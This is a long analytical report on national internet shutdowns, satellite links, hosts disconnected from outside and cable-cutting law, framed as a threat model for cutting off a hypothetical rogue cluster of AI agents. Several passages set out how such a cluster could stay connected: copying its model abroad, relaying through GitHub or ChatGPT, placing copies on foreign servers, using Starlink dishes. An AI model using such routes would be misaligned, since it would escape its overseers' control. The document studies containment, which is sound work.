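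The bad connections seem to have reduced human traffic more than automated traffic. Aceto and colleagues found that web traffic classed as probably human by the network company Cloudflare had fallen to about 35% of its earlier maximum by 4 January, while automated programs made up a growing share. A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the drop. Still, slowing a country's internet would be a weak measure against a rogue cluster, because its agents can keep retrying a failed connection long after a person would give up.

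At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC began to withdraw its IPv6 routes. IPv6 accounted for less than 1% of traffic into Iran, so few users would have noticed. In hindsight, the withdrawal was a publicly visible warning almost five hours before the main cut. IPv4 traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC (20:00 in Tehran) and had nearly stopped by 18:45. At 19:00 TIC also disconnected from some of its foreign upstream providers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

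More than two hours is slow for a company that controls the main gateway, since most of Egypt's routes disappeared in 20 minutes. The authorities also took down the domestic network, landlines and the privileged SIM cards that had kept working during the 2025 shutdown. Aceto and colleagues treat this as a deliberate attempt to isolate people completely. IODA cites the digital rights group Project Ainita, which thought the operation looked rushed. A rushed operation seems the more likely reason that favoured users were cut off too, although the government may have accepted this for a few days.

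Universities regained access through IPM for several hours on 9 January. From 13 January, traffic to TIC's own network began to rise by day and fall at night. Madory thinks this traffic probably came from allowlisted users whose connections TIC was relaying.

A little traffic returned on 18 January but soon disappeared. Aceto and colleagues date the end of the shutdown to that day, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it to 25 January, when scans began to find more Iranian computers. Traffic recovered more steadily from 27 January, but only to about a quarter of its earlier level.

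For the next month, ordinary users could reach only an allowlist of foreign services. Filterwatch's list included Google Search, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required tools for getting around the censorship. Even on an ordinary connection, a rogue cluster's agents could have exchanged code and messages with the outside world through GitHub, or asked ChatGPT to do some of their work.

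### Who stayed online in the second shutdown

The second shutdown began within hours of the first US and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC and some of the rest at 11:47. Less than 1% of normal traffic remained. NetBlocks later called this the longest nationwide blackout on record, although the Internet Society's list includes one that lasted 102 days.

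The remaining traffic came from people and organisations that the state had allowlisted. Senior officials, state media figures and other allies had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. Larger institutions got access at their premises, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation Iran's Strategic Internet Shutdown* (2026). In a trial that began in January at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register fixed internet addresses and sign a promise not to misuse the connection.

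The government said it needed the shutdown to defend the country against cyberattacks and spying. But in March a spokesperson announced that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further" (Madory 2026, *Iran's Internet Blackout*). Madory also quotes a Tehran sociologist who pointed out that military officials and diplomats, the more likely targets of a cyberattack, had kept their access.

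On 14 April the government formally introduced Internet Pro, which gave approved businesses and other selected users unfiltered access, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Mobile operators advertised it while most of their customers were still offline. By then, allowlisted traffic was growing steadily and was orders of magnitude greater than in the first ten days of January's shutdown.

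Some people on the allowlist shared their connections with others. Traffic dropped on 15 March, about two weeks into the shutdown, when the authorities reportedly cracked down. Residents of Tehran at times paid around $7.50 per gigabyte, about 100 times the normal price. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte AI model abroad would cost only $7,500. The copy would take less than five days over one mobile connection with an assumed upload speed of 20 Mbit/s.

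The block also failed once, on 12 March, when the main fixed-line company, TCI, regained international service for 40 minutes while its routes were unstable. Madory suspects that the instability removed the block by accident. At 10 Gbit/s, 40 minutes is enough to copy the one-terabyte model three times.

### What outsiders could measure

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka studied the shutdowns in three ways. They took daily counts from Censys, a company that scans the internet for computers that respond. They used BGP records to see which address blocks networks were announcing. Starting in April, they sent test packets from rented servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks.

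Censys's count of visible hosts in Iran, meaning addresses that appeared to answer a scan, fell from about 935,000 before the first shutdown to about 19,000 on 24 January. In the second shutdown it settled at 10,000–11,000 in late March and early April. Even these counts include some dead hosts, because Censys can list a host for up to 72 hours after it stops answering. On the lowest day, 18 March, only about 3,700 of the 9,873 listed hosts were responding.

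This delay also affects the dates. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say the second shutdown began on 1 March and lasted 86 days. Traffic measurements, which are better evidence of when people lost service, show that most traffic had already stopped on 28 February.

After each shutdown, the number of visible hosts rose to about 3.6 times its original level, but most of the new hosts didn't exist. About 89% of all visible hosts now answered on UDP port 5353, which devices use to find services on a local network, up from 6.7% before the shutdowns.

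To find out what was answering, the researchers sent queries on this port to every address in 20 blocks of 256. Queries from four of the five servers got replies from about 93% of the addresses. Each block has two addresses that can't belong to an individual device, and nearly all of those replied too. Every reply was the same 46 bytes. The researchers concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was forging the replies. It may be part of a new filtering system, since the replies became common only after the first shutdown.

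The false replies also made access appear to return before it did. Visible hosts rose from about 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May, but nearly all the increase came from the gateway equipment's false replies. Kentik's traffic data showed that the allowlist was in fact growing, and someone who knew about Internet Pro could easily have mistaken the extra hosts for evidence of that growth.

The test packets were a more reliable measure. For 18 days in April, about 97% of the tested addresses didn't reply to any of the five locations. On 26 May, the share that could be reached rose from about 2% to 10.5%. Roughly 430 address blocks changed at all five locations within the same 18 hours, while the number of announced blocks barely changed. This is good evidence that one central authority lifted the restrictions. Many of the tested addresses may never have had a computer behind them, and there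 were no tests from before the shutdown for comparison, so the 10.5% can't be read as the share of Iran that was back online.

None of these methods shows how well the domestic network worked. Measuring that requires someone inside the country, and IODA warns that the authorities would treat such measurements as sedition. An outsider trying to confirm that a rogue cluster had lost its connection would have a similar problem. BGP might show no change, and silence from the cluster's addresses wouldn't prove that the cluster could no longer send data out.

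### What the second shutdown cost and why it ended

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct cost at $30–40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. At that rate, direct losses over 87 days would be $2.6–3.5 billion. The fact-checking site FactNameh separately estimated the cost at about $40 million a day. These estimates are rough because the war and a US blockade of Iranian ports were damaging the economy at the same time. The communications minister said about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet.

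President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had promised in his campaign to ease internet restrictions, set up a special committee on 12 May. According to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), 11 of its 15 members met on 25 May and voted 9–2 to restore access. Service began to return the next day. Within hours, an administrative court suspended the committee's authority after a complaint from four people, including a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. The restoration went ahead anyway. Officials argued that the committee's powers came from the Supreme National Security Council, which ranks above the cyberspace council.

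Businesses had been losing money since the beginning of March, so the cost alone doesn't explain the timing. By late May, the president had moved the decision to a body that favoured reconnection, and the Associated Press reports that negotiators seemed close to a more lasting truce. Public opinion may also have helped. In a survey the president's office published after the vote, only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

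Fixed-line networks began to recover at about 12:00 UTC on 26 May, and mobile networks followed about four hours later. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic that day at up to 40% of its maximum for the year so far. By 28 May, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of normal, while Kentik put traffic at about 60%. NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect and Kentik measures how much data they transfer, so both figures could be right.

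Filterwatch argues that the authorities reopened the gateway to look good to monitors while deliberately keeping connections slow. The head of TIC said that traffic needed several days to recover, and it did rise quickly over the first two days. But Filterwatch also describes artificial delays and restrictions on some kinds of traffic, which a slow recovery wouldn't explain, though the motive is harder to establish than the restrictions.

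Users in several cities reported worse connections again in August. One said that only people with Internet Pro could connect, at ten times the cost, according to Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026). A government spokesperson later confirmed that agencies sometimes slow the internet, and blamed wartime conditions (VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026)). The US non-profit Freedom House now describes Iran's internet as "two-tier", according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026).

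Another shutdown is quite possible. On 1 December the war was still unresolved and officials were worried about protests on the anniversary of January's unrest, according to El Nuevo Día's *La guerra agrava la crisis de servicios básicos en Irán* (2026). The government could now begin a shutdown with an allowlist it spent months building.

### Keeping one facility online

A state that can exempt an official's phone from a shutdown can also exempt a data centre, which is in some ways easier because it stays in one place and uses a known set of addresses. Even at the lowest point of the second shutdown, scans repeatedly found 1,228 hosts at HostIran, a hosting company whose routes all passed through Iran's gateways. TIC must have been letting at least some of their traffic through, though it may not have chosen those particular computers.

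If a rogue cluster earned money for the government or did work for its military, officials might well keep it online while they disconnected everyone else. The public would then suffer the harms of a national shutdown without being protected from the cluster. Foreign governments also couldn't treat news reports of a national shutdown as proof that the cluster was offline.

Disconnecting a single organisation while leaving the public online is also practical in Iran. In January, the state-owned Pars Oil & Gas Company began withdrawing its own BGP routes every evening and announcing them again at about 8 am. The harder problem is that the people able to cut off a cluster might not want to.

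### Services that never crossed the gateway

Some Iranian services seemed to survive the shutdown because foreign networks carried their traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked which networks lay on the BGP paths to each service that seemed to survive. For ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers websites for other businesses, only about 2% of the paths crossed an Iranian gateway. The company announces the same addresses from sites in several countries, a method called anycast, and networks usually send each visitor to a nearby site.

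Visitors abroad were mostly reaching ArvanCloud's sites abroad, and TIC had no way to stop them, so ArvanCloud's survival doesn't show that a computer inside Iran had its own way out. If a rogue cluster had placed copies of its software on foreign servers before a shutdown, those copies would keep running. They would lose contact with the AI chips in Iran, but whether that mattered would depend on whether they could rent computing power elsewhere.

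A shutdown can also cut off only part of a company's network. SabaIdea, which runs the video sites Aparat and Filimo, had 15 address blocks. Five had possible paths through a foreign provider and stayed reachable, while the shutdown cut off the other ten. Someone who tested only one address could have wrongly concluded that the whole company was online or offline.

Public BGP records allow the same check to be run on a data centre before an emergency. It would show which foreign providers, if any, would have to help cut it off. The check would miss any connection that uses someone else's addresses, such as one through a mobile SIM card or a rooftop satellite dish.

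## Satellite links during shutdowns

A rooftop dish can connect a building to the internet without using the national gateway, but the satellite operator can switch the dish off remotely. SpaceX, the US company that runs the Starlink network, cut off users in Uganda in January 2026 at the request of the country's regulator. The same month, it waived its fees in Iran, whose government had been trying to get the service stopped since 2023. Satellite service therefore moves control of the link from the host government to the operator, and the government can regain only part of that control.

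### From the dish to the ground station

Starlink's satellites orbit about 550 km up, according to Euronews (2026). A terminal (the dish and its electronics) doesn't need a ground station nearby, because satellites can pass its packets to one another by laser until one can reach a station. A terminal in Iran can therefore use a ground station in another country.

Each Starlink satellite crosses the sky in three to five minutes, according to Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks*, so the terminal must keep switching satellites. The terminal needs its position and the exact time to aim its narrow beam. It usually gets both from GPS, as Pultarova and Kim (2026) explain in *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*.

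A message and its reply need at least 7 milliseconds to travel via a satellite 550 km up. Real round trips take tens of milliseconds because of processing, queues and the fibre at the other end. Tonga's emergency satellite service in 2022 had a round trip of 670 milliseconds, which is typical of satellites about 36,000 km up.

Starlink's speeds depend on the location, the time of day and how many customers share a satellite. For our arithmetic, we assume that an ordinary terminal downloads at 150 Mbit/s and uploads at 20 Mbit/s, with a round-trip delay of around 40 milliseconds. We also assume that a large fixed gateway, with several bigger antennas serving a town or a telecoms company, carries 10 Gbit/s each way with a similar delay.

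| Cluster's activity | Ordinary terminals | Large gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 30,000 agents, 48 Mbit/s | 3 | 0.5% of one |
| Web pages, 10 Gbit/s of downloads | 67 | 1 |
| Video calls, 60 Gbit/s each way | 3,000 | 6 |
| Copying a 1 TB model | 4.6 days on one terminal | 13 minutes on one gateway |

Three dishes could carry everything the agents write. The dish counts for web pages and video are minimums, because dozens of dishes on one site would compete for the same satellites. If a cluster lost its fibre and had a few dishes, its agents could still send emails and commands, but they would lose most of their browsing and nearly all of their video calls.

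### Starlink in Iran

Nobody, except perhaps SpaceX, has a firm count of the Starlink terminals in Iran. Uren (2026), in *You Can't Block Space Internet*, cites digital activists' estimate of about 50,000, which would be one for every 1,800 people. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, thinks there are at most 10,000, according to The Insider's *Власти Ирана заявили о конфискации нескольких сотен терминалов Starlink*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US government had 6,000 smuggled in. A terminal costs more than $1,000 on the black market, about two months' average pay, so owners often share the connection with neighbours, and there are many more users than terminals.

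During Iran's shutdown in January, the authorities broadcast false GPS signals, which mislead a Starlink terminal about its location. They probably also jammed Starlink's own frequencies in some neighbourhoods. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) reports that digital rights groups considered the jamming unprecedented for Iran.

Estimates of the damage vary widely:

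- Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, reported that some areas had lost 80% of packets between 8 and 10 January. He was relaying anonymous reports from users, and Militarnyi describes how news outlets went on to repeat the figure as if it applied to the whole country.
- Euronews reports losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran.
- Data from a single terminal showed a steady 20% loss over 24 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026).
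- NasNet, a group of Iranian activists, said losses in Tehran fell from about 35% to about 10% after it worked with Starlink's engineers.

In October 2026 an Iranian official first claimed credit for disrupting Starlink. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said Iran had disrupted about 80% of Starlink's packets in the country and made much of the rest useless, according to Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. He did not say which technology Iran had used, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*.

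Aghamiri has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and his figure matches the worst one from the activists. Reuters reported on 13 January that Starlink still worked in some places, according to Cybernews' *Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline, warns satellites are now military targets*. But the most dismissive accounts of the jamming also have a weakness, because Militarnyi's article and much of Pultarova and Kim's reflect the views of SkyLinker, a website run by Volodymyr Stepanets, who admires Starlink and has helped Ukrainian troops use it. None of these figures is a national measurement. The jamming most likely disrupted Starlink severely in parts of Tehran and perhaps other big cities for a few days, and much less elsewhere.

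A cluster might still be able to communicate despite heavy packet loss. Filterwatch (2026) cites an analyst who put losses at 30–80% and noted that short messages can still arrive, because software resends missing packets, while video calls and browsing fail. At a 35% loss, each packet needs about 1.5 attempts on average, so the agents' text would need 74 Mbit/s, or four terminals. At 80%, each packet needs five attempts on average, and the text would need 240 Mbit/s, or twelve terminals. The agents would need more terminals in practice, because ordinary internet software slows down sharply when packets go missing.

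The authorities also went after the terminals and the people who used them. They flew drones over houses to find dishes, and on 20 January reports emerged that they had arrested 14 young protesters who had gathered in a villa outside Tehran to get online. By March the intelligence ministry had announced the seizure of several hundred terminals, less than a tenth of the total even on Klimarev's low estimate. Owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years, according to Euronews. Pultarova and Kim report that the authorities treat Starlink use as espionage, which can be punished by death.

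A data centre would be a much easier target than tens of thousands of hidden dishes. Stepanets says a jammer has to be close to the terminals and affects an area only about 10 km across. That makes jamming a poor way to silence the hidden dishes, but it may be enough for one building at a known address. The police could also go there and unplug the dishes.

### Why Norway received the complaint

Under the ITU's rules, a terminal may transmit only with the permission of the country it is in. Norway registered the Starlink network with the ITU, so Iran has directed most of its complaints to Norway. Iran's case has been before the ITU's Radio Regulations Board since March 2023, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

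Iran told the board that it could not find every terminal, because they are small and portable and the country is vast. Norway replied that the operator could not practicably check whether each terminal worldwide was somewhere it was not authorised. In 2025 the board sided with Iran on this point, ruling that once a country reports unauthorised transmissions, the operator must act as far as it can, even if the country cannot say where the terminals are.

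SpaceX then undermined Norway's argument by disabling more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds. The board took this as proof that the company can locate terminals and switch them off remotely. Norway still refused to act without an explicit legal requirement, and the United States argued that the board was exceeding its mandate. At its first meeting of 2026, the board found Norway in breach of its obligations but concluded that it had no power to suspend the network's frequencies.

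Iran filed another submission in June. In October it summoned the Norwegian ambassador, according to Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*. After more than three years, Iran had won most of the legal argument but had not managed to disconnect anyone that way.

### Uganda's two cut-offs

Uganda stopped Starlink 12 days before it stopped the rest of the public internet, and it used different legal grounds for each. In December 2025 the government restricted imports of Starlink equipment. On 1 January 2026 Starlink disabled its service in the country after a request from the Uganda Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, according to Internet Society's *internet access suspended during elections*. This took 24 hours, according to the trade publication Space Intel Report.

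The legal ground was the lack of a licence. Citizen Digital's *Starlink blocks Ugandan users after government's request* reports on a letter to the UCC from SpaceX's Ben MacWilliams. He wrote that the company did not sell its service in Uganda, and that people using it there had bought and activated their terminals abroad and then imported them illegally. Developing Telecoms' *Starlink shuts down access to its satellite internet service in Uganda* adds that SpaceX's local company still had no licence. The two outlets date the letter a day apart, but they agree on who asked for the shutdown and why. Some commentators suspected that the real reason was the election on 15 January. The timing makes that plausible, though the missing licence would have been a sufficient ground at any time.

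The order to suspend public internet access took effect at 18:00 on 13 January, about a week after the UCC had promised not to block the internet. According to Business Times' *Temporary Suspension of Public Internet Access and Selected Mobile Services*, licensed operators had to block all non-essential public traffic on mobile networks, fibre, leased lines, radio links and satellite services. Any operator that could not filter its traffic this way had to shut down entirely. The satellite clause presumably covered any licensed provider that used satellites. It is very unlikely to have been aimed at Starlink, which had no licence and had already left.

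The UCC also issued an allowlist covering national referral hospitals, core banking and cash machine networks, tax payments, immigration, vote counting, utilities and air traffic control. Operators could not add to the list, had to send the UCC the exempt accounts, and had to report any suspected breach within 30 minutes. A local contact told the Internet Society that many exempt local services had broken. The shutdown lasted four days and five hours.

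An order like this would affect a data centre, unlike Sudan's exam shutdowns, which cut only mobile internet. A data centre that hosted a bank or government system on the list might still keep some connections.

Chad, like Uganda, has closed the satellite route. Pulse Ghana's *15 African countries that have restricted the internet or social media* cites an Access Now report that low-orbit satellite services also went off there in 2025. van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, argues that states can still control satellite internet through licensing, control of radio frequencies and seizure. Uganda fits her argument well, but Iran fits it only in part because it had no licensing agreement with Starlink to use as leverage and had to rely on jamming and police raids.

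Both governments complained that people were using Starlink without permission. The difference was probably political. In Uganda, SpaceX could hope to get a licence. In Iran, the US government had exempted Starlink from sanctions and wanted the service to continue, and President Trump had said he would talk to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, about restoring internet access.

### Who can end a satellite link

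| Who | How | What they need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite operator | Disables a terminal, or all terminals in an area | Which terminal or area, and why |
| A state with authority over the operator | Orders the operator to disconnect | The area, and enough evidence to justify the order |
| The host state's regulator | Asks the operator to disable unlicensed terminals | That such terminals are in use, but not where each one is |
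| The host state, by interference | Jams the link or sends false GPS signals | The terminal's location to within a few kilometres |
| The host state, by seizure | Takes the terminal or cuts its power | The exact building |

The satellite operator can cut links faster and more completely than anyone else, but it may not know that it has a reason to. SpaceX can locate a terminal, but it can't easily tell that the customer is passing traffic for AI agents in a data centre across town. To rule that out, it would have to switch off service across a whole city or country, as it did in Uganda, and that would also disconnect anyone relying on satellites as a backup for a broken cable.

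The company can also be slow to decide, even when it has the information. Uren writes that SpaceX let the problem of the scam compounds worsen until a US congressional committee announced an investigation, and that within a week of that announcement the company said it had disabled the 2,500 terminals.

If SpaceX cut off a cluster, the cluster would for now have few alternatives. As of January 2026, the rival network OneWeb had about 650 satellites to Starlink's 9,400 and far less capacity, and Amazon had only recently begun launching its own. As these networks grow, more companies will have to agree to cut a cluster off. Control is also split for services that connect satellites directly to ordinary phones, because SpaceX offers them jointly with local mobile operators. Uren expects these services to be harder to jam and to trace than dishes.

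If the host government were protecting the cluster, a satellite link would be easier for an outside government to cut than a link through the host country's own network. The United States can't order Iran's gateway company to disconnect anyone, but it could probably get SpaceX to disable a dish in Iran.

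## Hosts disconnected from outside: HavenCo and McColo

Foreign companies can disconnect a host without help from the country it is in. HavenCo, which ran servers on a sea platform that claims to be a country, lost its cable link for two months after a telecoms company went bankrupt. McColo, a Californian company whose customers controlled networks of infected computers, lost both its internet connections in November 2008, about a day after a newspaper showed its providers what those customers were doing. Four days later it came back online for a few hours through another provider.

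### HavenCo's connection to the shore

Sealand is a wartime sea fort seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio operator, took it over in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality, which neither Britain nor the United States recognises. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, describes how two programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, chose it for a "data haven", where customers could keep data out of reach of their own countries' laws.

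HavenCo opened in 2000. Its founders thought Britain might cut the company's network links, so they planned links to several countries, with satellites as a backup. They also told investors that in the worst case they would accept British law and run an ordinary British hosting business.

The connection HavenCo got was much weaker. The fibre-optic cable to England wasn't ready on time, and the company that later provided service over it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. During the two-month outage that followed, HavenCo relied on a 128 kbit/s satellite link. Attackers also flooded its network with junk traffic, sometimes knocking it offline for days.

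A link that slow would severely limit a remote cluster. It could carry the text of about 80 agents at the writing speed assumed earlier, and copying the one-terabyte model over it would take about two years.

Grimmelmann describes no attempt by Britain or any other government to cut HavenCo off. Britain could probably have done so easily, because the fibre came ashore in England, where British law applied to whoever ran that end. The platform has also been inside British territorial waters since 1987, when Britain extended them from three miles to twelve. In 1968 an English court found that the Firearms Act didn't apply on the platform, because Parliament hadn't extended it that far. Sealand's supporters cite the case, but Grimmelmann points out that the judge accepted that Parliament could extend the Act.

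Grimmelmann thinks Sealand's main protection is the Ministry of Defence's reluctance to use violence against the people on the platform. That reluctance would not have helped HavenCo much if Britain had ordered a company on shore to disconnect the cable.

### Why HavenCo failed

A better connection probably wouldn't have saved HavenCo. Its founders had predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but it had only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Lackey estimated that its hosting cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, and few customers gained enough from it to justify the price. A company with offices in France has to hand over its data if a French court orders it to, even if the data is on a platform in the North Sea. Gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country had to set up a business there, and then usually bought local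 hosting too.

HavenCo also fell out with the Bates family. In May 2002 an entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand, using DVDs he had bought, without the studios' permission. The family refused because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey decided to leave, and that November Sealand agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says Sealand broke the agreement within days, locked him out and kept the servers. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes his account. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

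Much of this history comes from Lackey, who had reason to blame the Bates family and said he was still owed $220,000. His description of the outages is easier to believe because it reflects badly on a network he helped to run.

HavenCo's commercial failure is weak evidence about a government-backed rogue cluster, which might not need paying customers. The dispute over the films is more relevant. The Bates family had insisted for decades that Sealand was independent, yet they turned away business because they merely expected foreign pressure. A real state could resist such pressure for much longer, though it would have more trade to lose.

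### How McColo lost its connections

McColo's servers were in San Jose, California, but the people who controlled it were in Moscow, according to *Another one bytes the dust* (2008) by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam. McColo's customers hosted child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and botnet controllers, among other things, according to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009). The controllers were servers that directed infected computers around the world to send spam.

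Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years. Security Fix, a Washington Post blog, then studied the company for four months, according to eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline* (2008). The blog gathered evidence from several groups of security researchers who had traced botnets to McColo's servers.

On Monday 10 November the Post contacted McColo's upstream providers, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. There were two main ones, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. Hurricane Electric's marketing director said that the company looked into the matter, saw how big the problem was and ended all its connections to McColo within an hour. The email security firm IronPort saw McColo go offline at 1:30 pm California time on Tuesday, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*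 (2008). (Spamhaus gives Wednesday, but Clayton's email records also point to Tuesday.)

The providers therefore took about a day to decide and act, after years of complaints had achieved nothing. Press attention probably mattered as well as the evidence, because a provider that kept McColo online would have had to explain itself in the Post. Spamhaus also concluded that only a large joint effort including the press could remove such a host.

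### The fall in spam

Researchers had predicted that disconnecting McColo would halve the world's spam. IronPort measured a fall of more than 40% and Spamhaus about 60%, while other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the lowest figures came from organisations that counted spam only after rejecting messages from known infected computers. Those organisations were already blocking most botnet spam, so they saw little change when it stopped.

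Clayton checked the fall against records from early October to late November at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary email stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply and varied much less from day to day. The biggest change was in messages to nonexistent addresses, which the provider rejected automatically for some customers. It rejected as many as 900,000 on some days before the cut, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. These are one provider's figures, but together with the worldwide measurements they leave little doubt that the disconnection caused the fall.

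The effect was so large because one company hosted the controllers of six major botnets. The infected computers stayed infected but lost contact with the servers that gave them instructions on what to send, as Egypt's botnet computers apparently did in 2011. AI agents already running on computers abroad might not need instructions, so cutting off a rogue cluster might have a much smaller immediate effect.

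### A few hours back online

On Saturday 15 November, McColo got a connection through a company that resold bandwidth from Telia, a European network company with equipment in San Jose. Telia cancelled the connection within a few hours, but by then the infected computers had begun sending spam again.

After Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing disconnected McColo, it stayed offline for four days only because nobody else had sold it a connection. Spamhaus assumed that the reseller hadn't heard the news, although it had been public for days. One seller that doesn't know about a disconnection, or won't go along with it, can therefore undo it. But a reseller depends on a provider of its own, in this case Telia, which corrected the mistake the same day.

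Cutting off McColo also didn't hold back its customers for long. Many of the controllers had been at Intercage, another American host, before it went offline in October 2008. After McColo's disconnection, some began moving to Russia. Spamhaus expected the criminals to infect many more computers to replace the ones they had lost. Clayton, citing a Google report from March 2009, calls the fall in spam temporary, so spam had at least begun to recover within about four months. Spamhaus also assumed that the cut had set back any police investigations into McColo's customers.

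### Disconnecting a cluster that a government protects

A government that protected a rogue cluster couldn't directly stop a foreign provider from disconnecting it the way Hurricane Electric disconnected McColo. It could threaten the provider's business in the country, but the provider would still control its own equipment, as Airtel did in Nepal.

The provider would have more trouble working out what to disconnect than McColo's providers did. McColo bought its connections directly from them and had its own addresses, so they could disconnect the whole company and nobody else. In a country with one state gateway, the foreign provider's customer is the gateway company. The provider could discard traffic to and from the cluster's addresses, but the government could give the cluster new ones or mix its traffic with everyone else's. The provider would then have to choose between leaving the cluster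 online and disconnecting the whole country.

Providers would also have to agree with each other. McColo had two main providers, both doing business in the United States. A national gateway may have several in different countries, some friendly to the government. If one refused to take part and had enough spare capacity, it could carry the cluster's traffic and collect the extra revenue. The others would probably not have long to persuade it, since in 2024 operators in Côte d'Ivoire moved most of their traffic to other cables in only about a day.

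The evidence against McColo was unusually easy to check. Many organisations had measured the spam independently, and researchers had traced it to particular servers. A rogue cluster's emails and logins, however, could look like the ordinary business of an AI company, and the best evidence might be inside the cluster, where the host government could keep investigators out. A provider asked to disconnect a country would probably also want a formal order from its own government. McColo's providers don't seem to have needed one.

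Disconnecting McColo took all its customers offline, including any who had done nothing wrong. Disconnecting a whole country to stop a protected cluster could do the kind of harm that Afghanistan's blackout did. Its government might keep the cluster's traffic mixed with the public's to discourage a cut.

### Cutting another state's cable

If companies abroad wouldn't act, a foreign government could cut the cable itself. The law on this depends mainly on where the cut happens and whether there is a war. *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* (Opderbeck, 2026) covers both.

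A government's legal authority is clearest at its own end of the cable. Opderbeck has no doubt that a state may control the landing stations on its soil and the cables in its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Blocking traffic to or from a particular country raises human rights questions, but it doesn't make a state a party to a war. A government with the far end of a cluster's cable on its territory could therefore order the operator there to disconnect it, if domestic law allowed this.

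The high seas lie beyond any state's jurisdiction. An 1884 convention made it an offence to break a cable there deliberately or through culpable negligence, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 requires states to punish this under their own laws. These rules were written mainly for fishing boats and merchant ships. On the high seas, only a warship's own state has jurisdiction over it, so another country's courts couldn't try the crew for cutting a cable.

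That immunity doesn't make the cut lawful. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding guide by legal experts to international law on cyber operations, concludes that customary law forbids states to damage submarine cables outside armed conflict. Customary law can bind states that haven't joined a treaty, including the United States, which has not ratified the 1982 convention. Opderbeck adds that cutting another state's internet cables without a legitimate defensive reason could count as an unlawful act of war.

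A government might argue that a rogue cluster gave it such a reason. The argument would be stronger if the cluster were already causing serious physical damage and the host government refused to stop it, and much weaker if the only evidence were a forecast of damage.

The UN Security Council could authorise a cut. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can authorise the complete or partial disruption of a country's communications. Opderbeck doubts that this power would help against cable sabotage, because China, Russia and the United States, the states most able to attack many cables, can each veto a decision. Any of them could likewise veto a cut to a rogue cluster that it had built or was protecting.

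During a war, a state may attack a cable only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that damaging it offers a definite military advantage. The harm to civilians must also be proportionate. Opderbeck thinks this test is broad enough to cover much internet infrastructure, since armies use the same networks as everyone else. A cluster that did military work for its government could make its cable a more obvious target.

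The main disagreement is about cables on the high seas that belong to neutral states or their companies. Douglas Burnett argues that states have long treated cables as proper wartime targets. In 1914, for example, a British ship cut five German telegraph cables. He also relies on the *Eastern Extension* arbitration over the US Navy's destruction of a British company's cables in Manila Bay in 1898. In 1923, the tribunal described depriving the enemy of communication as a principal aim of war at sea.

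James Kraska also defends that decision. He argues that nobody can separate military packets from ordinary ones or control which cables they take, so neutral cables can't be off limits to the countries at war. He compares the space inside a cable to the airwaves, which radio signals cross without regard to borders.

Opderbeck replies that this supports a right to send messages through neutral cables, not a right to break them. A cable is a physical object in a known place, and he would protect it like a neutral ship on the high seas. He also points out that the *Eastern Extension* cables lay in enemy waters and the British company operated under Spanish authority, so the tribunal didn't treat it as neutral. The wartime examples come from the telegraph era, when far less of civilian life depended on cables.

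Opderbeck's reading of the case is convincing, and it leaves Burnett and Kraska with little direct support for cutting a neutral cable in the open ocean. His comparison with ships is weaker, because a ship normally sails under one state's flag, while eighteen companies own SEA-ME-WE 5. It is unclear which country's neutrality would protect such a cable.

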